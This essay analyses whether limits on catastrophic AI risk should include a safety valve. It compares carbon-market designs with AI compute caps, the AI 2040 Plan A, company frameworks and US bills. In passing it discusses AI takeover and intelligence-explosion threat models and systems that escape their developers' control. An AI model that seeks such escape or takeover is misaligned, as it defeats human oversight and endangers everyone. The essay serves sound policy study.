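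*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in such research in the United States starts a global pandemic. It also cites estimates that an escaped influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. At $10 million a life, those estimates imply a yearly charge of $800 million to $800 billion for the whole field.

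### What published estimates imply

Shulman and Thornley's estimate is the easiest to convert into a permit price. They ask what the United States should pay for a 0.1-percentage-point cut, over a decade, in the risk of a global catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth at least $646 billion, or $646 million a permit. At $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, it is worth about $1.6 billion a permit. Both figures count only benefits to Americans.

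In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first calculates that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. That matches the $3.3 billion permit in the table. He then models how much a country should spend each year to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it.

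| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

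These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Output per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending removes a risk of 0.33%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the cost covered all ten years, no spending would be worthwhile in the baseline, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. A starting risk of 3%, or counting one future generation as Jones does, would make some spending worthwhile again. The $100,000 calculation does not have this problem, so it is a better guide to a permit price than the shares of GDP.

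### Why the standard rule favours a price

Weitzman's 1974 rule favours a price over a fixed quantity when each further unit does the same damage as the last. Permits for catastrophic risk meet that condition if damage is measured as expected loss, because the 500th permit adds the same one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as the first. The catastrophe itself would be sudden and enormous, but its probability rises steadily with the number of permits.

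Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people and the regulator issues 1,000 permits, for a total risk of 0.1%. Each permit then covers one expected death, valued here at $10 million. If safety work costs $50 million for each permit it saves, a strict budget makes developers spend $50 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. Selling unlimited extra permits at $10 million each would avoid that waste. If the work costs only $1 million for each permit saved, a price of $10 million per permit would lead developers to cut risk well below the budget, while a fixed budget gives them no reason to. By this reasoning, the best safety valve is a tax on risk, and the budget is unnecessary.

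The damage is only approximately constant, because a second catastrophe cannot kill the same people again. Ten independent risks of 0.1% produce a combined risk of 0.996% instead of 1%, a difference too small to change the result.

A tax would still have practical problems. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement and leakage among them. Leakage here would mean developers moving their work to places that do not charge for risk. Four other conditions could reverse the rule itself.

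### Developers that cannot pay

A price on risk restrains only those who expect to pay it. Economists and lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more damage than it has the money to pay for. Farquhar and colleagues point out that many universities that handle dangerous pathogens are in this position, and that a global pandemic would bankrupt even the largest insurers. Capping an operator's liability makes insurance possible but leaves part of the risk unpriced.

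Selling permits in advance solves part of this problem, because the developer pays whether or not anything goes wrong. For the same reason, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates.

For extinction, however, developers could not afford the right price. A developer with $10 billion to spend could buy an eighth of one permit, so the valve would go unused and the budget would hold as if there were no valve. If the regulator lowered the price to $100 million so that companies could use the valve, a permit would cost one 800th of the expected loss, and a developer would buy one whenever imposing a one-in-a-million risk on everybody earned it more than $100 million. At such a price, only a limit on the number of permits would hold the risk down.

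### Losses that no sum covers

Some people would not sell permits to risk extinction at any price. If extinction were an infinite loss, every permit would have to cost an infinite amount, but the right budget would also be zero, because even one permit would create an infinite expected loss. Treating the loss as infinite is therefore an argument against any risk budget above zero, with or without a valve.

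*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a less extreme version of this problem. It considers fat-tailed risks, in which the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. Under the paper's assumptions, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst sets one. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Nordhaus replied that it holds only with fat tails and strong risk aversion.

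Weitzman set the limit by treating the end of civilisation like an individual's death and giving it a very large but finite value. If that value is 1,000 years of consumption per person, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is five years of consumption, but people can't pay more than they have. If the value is 100 years, which is closer to ordinary estimates for a single life, the same formula gives about a third. A society, like a developer, can therefore reach the limit of what it can pay.

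Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity would pay large amounts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk could not fall to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the most advanced systems. The main exception in their model is when wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, because the gains from AI could then outweigh the risk.

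Shulman and Thornley warn against going much further. If governments gave overwhelming weight to the loss of all future generations, they would have to impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove them from office. In practice, a very high finite price would have much the same effect as a strict small budget, since hardly any developer would buy an extra permit.

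### Damage that jumps at a threshold

Economists who prefer a carbon tax usually favor caps instead if there is a climate threshold. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this exception by comparing the best tax with the best series of caps over fifty years. When damage rose smoothly with temperature, the tax was worth $138 billion and the caps $20 billion. When Pizer assumed that warming of more than 3°C would quickly ruin the economy, each policy was worth more than $34 trillion. The caps did better by over $600 billion, but that was less than 2% of the total, and their lead was no more than 10% in any case Pizer tried.

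The cap's advantage over the tax was small partly because a cap on emissions doesn't directly control temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a ton of emissions causes, so both the caps and the tax had to be stricter than necessary in most cases. Pizer also showed that if nobody knows where the threshold is, expected damage rises smoothly again, which weakens the case for a cap.

A limit on computing power, such as the one Christoph proposed, would have the same weakness, because nobody knows how much computing power would make a system catastrophic. Pizer's result suggests that a high enough price on computing power might work nearly as well as a cap. But the result assumes the government can always set a tax high enough to avoid the catastrophe, and Pizer concedes that this might not be possible. If developers cannot pay such a price, the cap's advantage could be much larger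 than 10%.

A permit for probability avoids the threshold only if the developers' risks do not combine. Suppose that emergency services can contain two AI incidents at once but not three, and that each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of an incident in the same month. The chance of three or more incidents is about 0.011%. If every developer's chance doubles to 2%, the chance of catastrophe rises nearly eightfold, to about 0.086%. Because damage rises steeply with each developer's risk, the rule favours a limit over a price. The regulator could instead price each developer's contribution to the chance of catastrophe, but it would have to recalculate everybody's price whenever one developer changed its plans.

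### Risks that nobody can measure well

A power plant can measure its carbon emissions, but no instrument can measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) shows how little ordinary evidence reveals about extremes by comparing two probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4% and the thin-tailed one gives less than one in a million. Two experts could agree on everything anyone had observed and still disagree about the price of a permit by a factor of 20,000.

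Errors in risk estimates are worse when developers share them. Independent errors would make some estimates too high and others too low, but if every developer trusted the same faulty safety test, all their estimates could be ten times too low. A budget of 1,000 permits would then allow a risk of 1% instead of 0.1%. A safety valve would make this worse, because each extra permit would also carry ten times its stated risk and cost a tenth of what it should. A reserve of 100 permits would limit the extra risk to 0.1%, while unlimited sales would leave it uncapped.

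When several developers rely on the same method, a flaw in it can also make their systems fail together. This lowers the total risk of extinction, since ten systems that fail together can cause extinction only once, but it makes three smaller incidents at once much more likely.

Permits could also end up with developers who underestimate their own risk. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, those who most underestimate a system's dangers are the most likely to release it. If developers reported their own risk, one that underestimated it by a factor of ten would need only a tenth as many permits as a careful rival with the same actual risk. Trout would include developers in the survey but suggests leaving out a company's own answer when setting its fee. That removes the direct incentive to lie but doesn't correct errors that experts share.

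### Could a later cut restore the odds?

California once had to match extra tons of emissions with cuts elsewhere, and RGGI's states made up for most of their first reserve sales by lowering later caps. A regulator could try to offset extra risk in the same way. The probability of surviving several years without a catastrophe is exp(−Σh), where h is each year's hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. When the risk is small, a year's hazard is almost equal to the probability of a catastrophe that year. Since the probability of surviving the whole period depends only on the sum of the hazards, a lower hazard later can cancel a higher one now.

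Suppose the budget allows a hazard of 0.1% a year for ten years, issued as 1,000 permits a year. In the third year the safety valve opens and developers buy 2,000 extra permits.

| | As planned | Extra risk, no repayment | Extra risk, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2, each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Year 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Years 4–7, each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Years 8–10, each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
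| Total hazard | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Chance of surviving all ten years | 99.005% | 98.807% | 99.005% |

If everybody believes in year 1 that the regulator will halve the hazard in years 4 to 7, the valve leaves the ten-year odds of catastrophe unchanged. But the danger comes earlier, and moving a 0.2% risk forward by an average of two and a half years shortens each person's life expectancy by nearly two days.

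Some risks also last beyond the year in which a developer takes them. If the developer had published a model that anybody could copy, and it added 0.02% to the hazard in each of the seven remaining years, the regulator would have to recover another 0.14%.

### Why a surviving regulator would not collect

If there has been no catastrophe by the start of year 4, the chance of reaching the end of year 10 without one depends only on the hazards still to come. That chance is 99.30% if the regulator returns to the original budget and 99.50% if it collects the debt by halving the hazard for four years. But the halving would have brought the same gain if developers had never bought the extra permits. If the regulator thought before the breach that 0.1% a year was the right balance between safety and the benefits of AI, the breach gives it no reason to choose 0.05% now, and developers would object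 on those grounds.

Requiring repayment is easier to justify for excess carbon emissions than for excess AI risk, because the extra tons are still in the air warming the planet. Even so, RGGI's states have no plan to recover their latest reserve sales, and California has dropped its matching rule. A regulator of AI risk would gain less from repayment than either of them.

The regulator would have one good reason to collect the debt. If it didn't, developers would expect it to forgive the next one too, and would buy more risk whenever the valve opened. But a government under pressure to allow a profitable or strategically important system may care more about that system than about its reputation for collecting debts.

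Requiring the cut first would avoid the problem. Developers could use extra permits in year 3 only if they had saved them in years 1 and 2, as companies do with carbon allowances. The total for the decade would then be fixed in advance, though a developer could still concentrate much of the risk in a single year.

The regulator could also spend the money from permit sales on cutting other catastrophic risks at once. Shulman and Thornley expect a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and more likely 0.5. That is between $80 million and $400 million for each permit's worth of risk.

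Selling a permit for $10 million would not raise enough to pay for a matching cut in risk at that cost, but selling one for $80 billion easily would. The cuts would have the same weakness as poor carbon offsets, to a greater degree. Shulman and Thornley's figures are judgments that nobody could check afterwards, and they argue that the government should fund these measures regardless of permit sales. If it did, paying for them with permit money would not make anyone safer.

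### After a catastrophe

Money collected in advance could help the survivors of a limited disaster, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of the loss. At $10 million per life, a developer that imposed a 0.01% risk of killing a million people would have paid $1 billion, and the loss would be $10 trillion. Insurers cover such gaps by pooling many separate risks, so premiums from thousands of houses pay for the few that burn down. The regulator would need to have sold the same risk 10,000 times, and saved all the money, to cover one such catastrophe.

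If everybody died, nobody would be left to compensate, and there would be no later year in which to cut the hazard. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

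## Which limits proposed or adopted for AI contain a safety valve?

No government limits the total probability of an AI catastrophe, so none has had to decide whether to sell extra allowances above such a limit. The closest proposal to a market in risk itself is the LessWrong post *Risk Contracts*, which no government or company has adopted. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a related idea, which would put a price on harm without limiting it. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set time.

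The limits proposed or adopted for AI either apply to inputs, such as chips, electricity and research computing, or let someone block a particular model. An input cap controls risk only as well as the input predicts risk. Few of these limits have a safety valve like those in carbon markets, though several have a gap that has a similar effect.

### Permits for robots and chips

The most ambitious permit system is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and intended mainly as a recommendation. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and the world delays it until 2040. Member countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and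 computing power equal to that of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

The plan limits the number of robots, and in its scenario companies want them so badly that a permit for one costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, according to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the plan. The cap has no safety valve, because the high price does not release more permits.

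At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion. The scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000 a person would cost about $15 trillion for 330 million Americans, so the robot permits alone could roughly pay for it. The government would therefore have a strong interest in how many it sold. If a 10% larger cap lowered the price by only 5%, revenue would rise by about $700 billion. Governments do change the supply of permits when they need money, as the EU did when it sold extra allowances to pay for REPowerEU.

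A modest reserve would matter less here than in a carbon market because the cap grows so fast. If a cap quadruples every year, a 10% reserve would bring forward only about 25 days of growth. But the regulator would have to calculate the next cap from the announced cap, not from the actual number of robots. Otherwise, 8 million extra robots in 2032 would become 32 million extra the following year.

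The permitted growth rate matters far more. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a compute cap-and-trade system that limits growth to one doubling a year. Over three years, that would multiply the total by eight, compared with 64 if it quadrupled each year.

A country could not add a valve to this system on its own, because the caps are part of an international deal. Extra permits sold in the United States would put the country over its agreed total. Plan A's main deterrent is that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. This penalty is far harsher than a fine, and neither side could use it in proportion to a small breach.

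The plan also has a trigger that works in the opposite direction to a carbon market's safety valve, which loosens a limit when the price rises. Ordinary consumer chips would not need permits at first. If their production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

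In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policies against inequality, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider state-issued permits for computing power and robots as a way to share income. They think that giving everybody a stake in capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, is more likely to work. Either policy could replace the dividend but would not limit the number of robots.

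### Allowances for running AI models

Bornstein and Bedi propose a market much closer to existing carbon programmes. Each large AI company would receive free allowances for the electric power it uses to run its models for customers. Companies could trade or bank allowances, and any company that used more power than its allowances covered would face a harsh penalty. The aim is to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete, with safety only a side benefit.

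The scheme does not fix a total, despite its name. A company's allowances equal the amount of computation it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per unit of computation and by an adjustment factor. If the benchmark is 0.9 and the factor is 1, a company that performs 100 units of computation receives 90 allowances, and if its business doubles it receives 180. Companies therefore receive more free allowances as demand grows, with no upper limit.

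Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and computation to fall with it, but their formula does not imply the second decline. If the benchmark halves and a company learns to do the same work with half the power, it can perform as much computation as before. The scheme limits waste but not total computation, much as a fuel-economy standard limits petrol per mile but not the distance driven.

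They also prove that a company uses less computation when allowances have a price. In their model, a company gains from computation at a diminishing rate and pays a constant cost *a* for each unit. With an allowance price *b*, its best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly the gains diminish. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units when allowances are free and about 7 when they cost 0.01.

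The formula does not include the number of allowances, so the proof would apply equally to a tax. The proof also takes the price as given. If every company were identical and held 10 allowances, none would need to buy one, the price would be zero and none would cut its use. With 8 allowances each, the price would have to rise to about 0.0056 to bring their total use down to the cap. A hard price ceiling of 0.004 would let each company use about 8.45 units, nearly 6% more than its 8 allowances cover.

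Bornstein and Bedi describe no reserve or price ceiling, and they give no amount for their penalty. If it were only a fixed tax on each missing allowance, it would act as a hard price ceiling. As a remedy, a regulator could use their adjustment factor, which they suggest lowering for companies that broke the rules the year before. For example, a company that exceeded 90 allowances by 10 could receive 80 the next year. This would work as a make-good rule only if the regulator applied it every time.

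They leave out the computing used to train new models, since they think a blanket cap would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. That is reasonable for their purpose. As a safety measure, though, their cap would not limit training, the activity that worries many safety researchers most, and a company could move its chips from serving customers to training.

### Fixed caps on computing power

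Most of the computing limits that safety advocates have proposed since 2023 involve no market. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, suggested in 2025 that international monitoring might apply to any collection of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

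A developer that reaches such a limit has to stop. It can't buy an exemption, and because nobody trades, no price shows how costly the limit has become. But a ceiling on each training run doesn't cap the total, since it allows any number of runs just below the threshold. The ceiling also loosens over time without anyone deciding to loosen it. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a run at the threshold would produce a system that had once needed eight times as much computation.

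The computing thresholds that governments have adopted do not forbid anything by themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk but may still train a larger model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, that share is about 66% today. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up a stronger system such as Plan A.

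When a cap limits the share of computing power a company may use for capabilities, the permitted amount rises with the company's total. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with 100 units that now uses 66 for capabilities would have to cut to 15, but it could use 66 again once it owned 440 units. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the cumulative computing power used for leading models doubles every six months. If a company's own supply grew that fast, it would have 440 units after about 13 months.

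Companies would log each use of their chips, classify it as capabilities work or other work, publish the shares and have an outside auditor check them. A company could not buy a permit to exceed the 15% limit, but it could get around the limit by misclassifying research or renting computing power that it left out of its report. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, call both serious loopholes and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%. Unlike a company that buys from California's reserve, it would pay no charge for the excess, and no auction result would show it.

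### When a rival drops its safeguards

AI companies have also set limits on themselves, in published frameworks that state which safeguards a model must have before they train or release it. Several have included a clause that lets the company relax its limits depending on what competitors do. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

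Anthropic's policy of 2024 and 2025 had a similar footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take. The industry-wide steps need no release clause, because Anthropic has not promised to take them alone.

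Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other developers did too. Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect, because its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that test if a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage.

Unlike a polluter that buys extra permits, a company that relaxes a safeguard pays nobody and saves the cost of the safeguard. Its use of the valve is therefore limited only by conditions that it interprets itself, such as whether an increase in risk is "meaningful".

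OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival is a real restriction, but the limit depends on how much risk the rival takes. A hard ceiling in a carbon market at least fixes the price. Suppose three developers each impose a 0.1% yearly risk with full safeguards and 0.4% without them. One drops its safeguards, and the other two then relax theirs until their risk is just under 0.4%. Total risk rises from 0.3% to almost 1.2%, even though those two kept their promises. If a new competitor imposes a 1% risk, the others may raise theirs to just under 1%.

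The argument that a company adds little risk once a rival has acted is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own system, because each system can fail separately. If a rival already imposes a 1% risk, another developer's independent 0.4% risk raises the total to 1.396%, so nearly all of the 0.4% is additional.

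The clauses also treat the rival's behaviour as something the company cannot influence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, a company that speeds up because a rival is close behind may be helping that rival keep up.

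### Bills and fines

By December 2026 Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but officials could decline to set a limit or set a loose one, so the draft guarantees no particular total. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If computing power for leading models keeps doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time. The draft would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties without being told to, which would impose a cost after the harm but would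 not set a limit.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Licensing limits each model but not the number of models approved. If the regulator approved ten models a year and each carried a 0.01% risk, the total risk would be about 0.1%, and approving twenty would double it, without anyone having announced either total in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it has no fixed limit for a valve to loosen.

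Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A law with that effect would loosen the limit for every developer, regardless of the price or the risk.

Some existing laws contain a safety valve that isn't labelled as one, a fine that costs less than compliance. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. Because the company writes the framework, it can also include a clause that loosens its commitments in response to competitors, and use that clause without breaking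 the law. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3% would be $1.5 billion, which could still be worth paying if the model were profitable enough. But the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power serves the same purpose as the EU carbon market's rule that a company must still surrender its missing allowances after paying the fine.

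| Limit | What it restricts | What happens when it binds | Closest carbon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's permits | Robots and computing power in each country | The permit price rises | Cap with no valve |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power per unit of computation | Companies buy allowances or pay a penalty | Hard ceiling, if the penalty is a fixed tax |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Companies move chips to other work | No valve, but no fixed total either |
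| Competitor clauses | Models without the required safeguards | The company may relax them if a rival has | Release at the company's own discretion |
| SAFE AI draft | Growth in capabilities, if officials choose | Officials decide | Release at officials' discretion |
| MONITOR Act | Release of models without approval | Officials approve or refuse | Release at officials' discretion |
| SB 53 | Breaches of a company's own framework | The company pays up to $1 million | Hard ceiling at a very low price |

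### Would a valve make an AI limit more durable?

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives a reason to prefer a flexible limit, though it applies that reason to the limit as a whole and not to a valve. It predicts that a complete and permanent pause would collapse within years or decades, and that the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. It also argues that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed, and that controlled growth gives companies and voters more to lose by ending the deal. Someone who accepts this could argue that a reserve of permits would help for the same reason, by easing a shortage before it led to a campaign to leave the deal.

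An AI agreement may break down because countries fear that others are cutting corners, however, rather than because of a permit shortage. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal, in which each country can take its time because it need not worry about the other cutting corners. If American companies could buy extra permits whenever the price was high, China would have to worry again. A valve could therefore reduce pressure to leave the agreement at home while increasing it abroad. Opening the valve in every country at once, in fixed proportions, would avoid this, but the countries would need to agree on those proportions before anyone knew whose companies would be short of permits.

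Uncertainty about the right limit is a better argument for a valve. A cap on chips set far too low would prevent a lot of economic output and medical research. The regulator could learn from a high permit price how much its limit was costing, but a flat ban would produce no such price.

In AI, a high permit price may also be a sign of danger. When a cold winter raises the price of carbon allowances, each ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage as before. When a breakthrough makes every chip more productive, companies will pay more for permits, and each chip may also do more harm in the wrong hands or under the control of a misaligned system. A price trigger would then release extra permits just as each chip became riskier. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that when the costs and benefits of cutting pollution tend to rise together, the case for fixing the quantity rather than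 the price gets stronger. The same reasoning counts against a price-triggered valve on AI, unless the ceiling rises with the risk per chip.

Extra chips also stay in use after the shortage ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal depends on both the United States and China staying convinced that a fast race is too dangerous, but presidents will change and public support may fade. The more computing power and robots the world has built by then, the faster a new race could go, and destroying data centres would not be enough if factories could quickly replace them. Every permit a valve released would add to that stock. But researchers would have had longer to learn how to control advanced AI before the race resumed, and whether that outweighs the extra hardware depends on how quickly they learn.

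Plan A has a safety valve that depends on evidence of safety rather than price, so a rise in the value of AI would not open it automatically. Rodriguez and Cox report that its pause on more capable AI, planned for the mid-2030s, could go on indefinitely if researchers have not worked out how to make such systems reliably share human goals. Officials would still have to judge the evidence while companies and voters pressed them to move on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, does not expect researchers to solve the problem in time.
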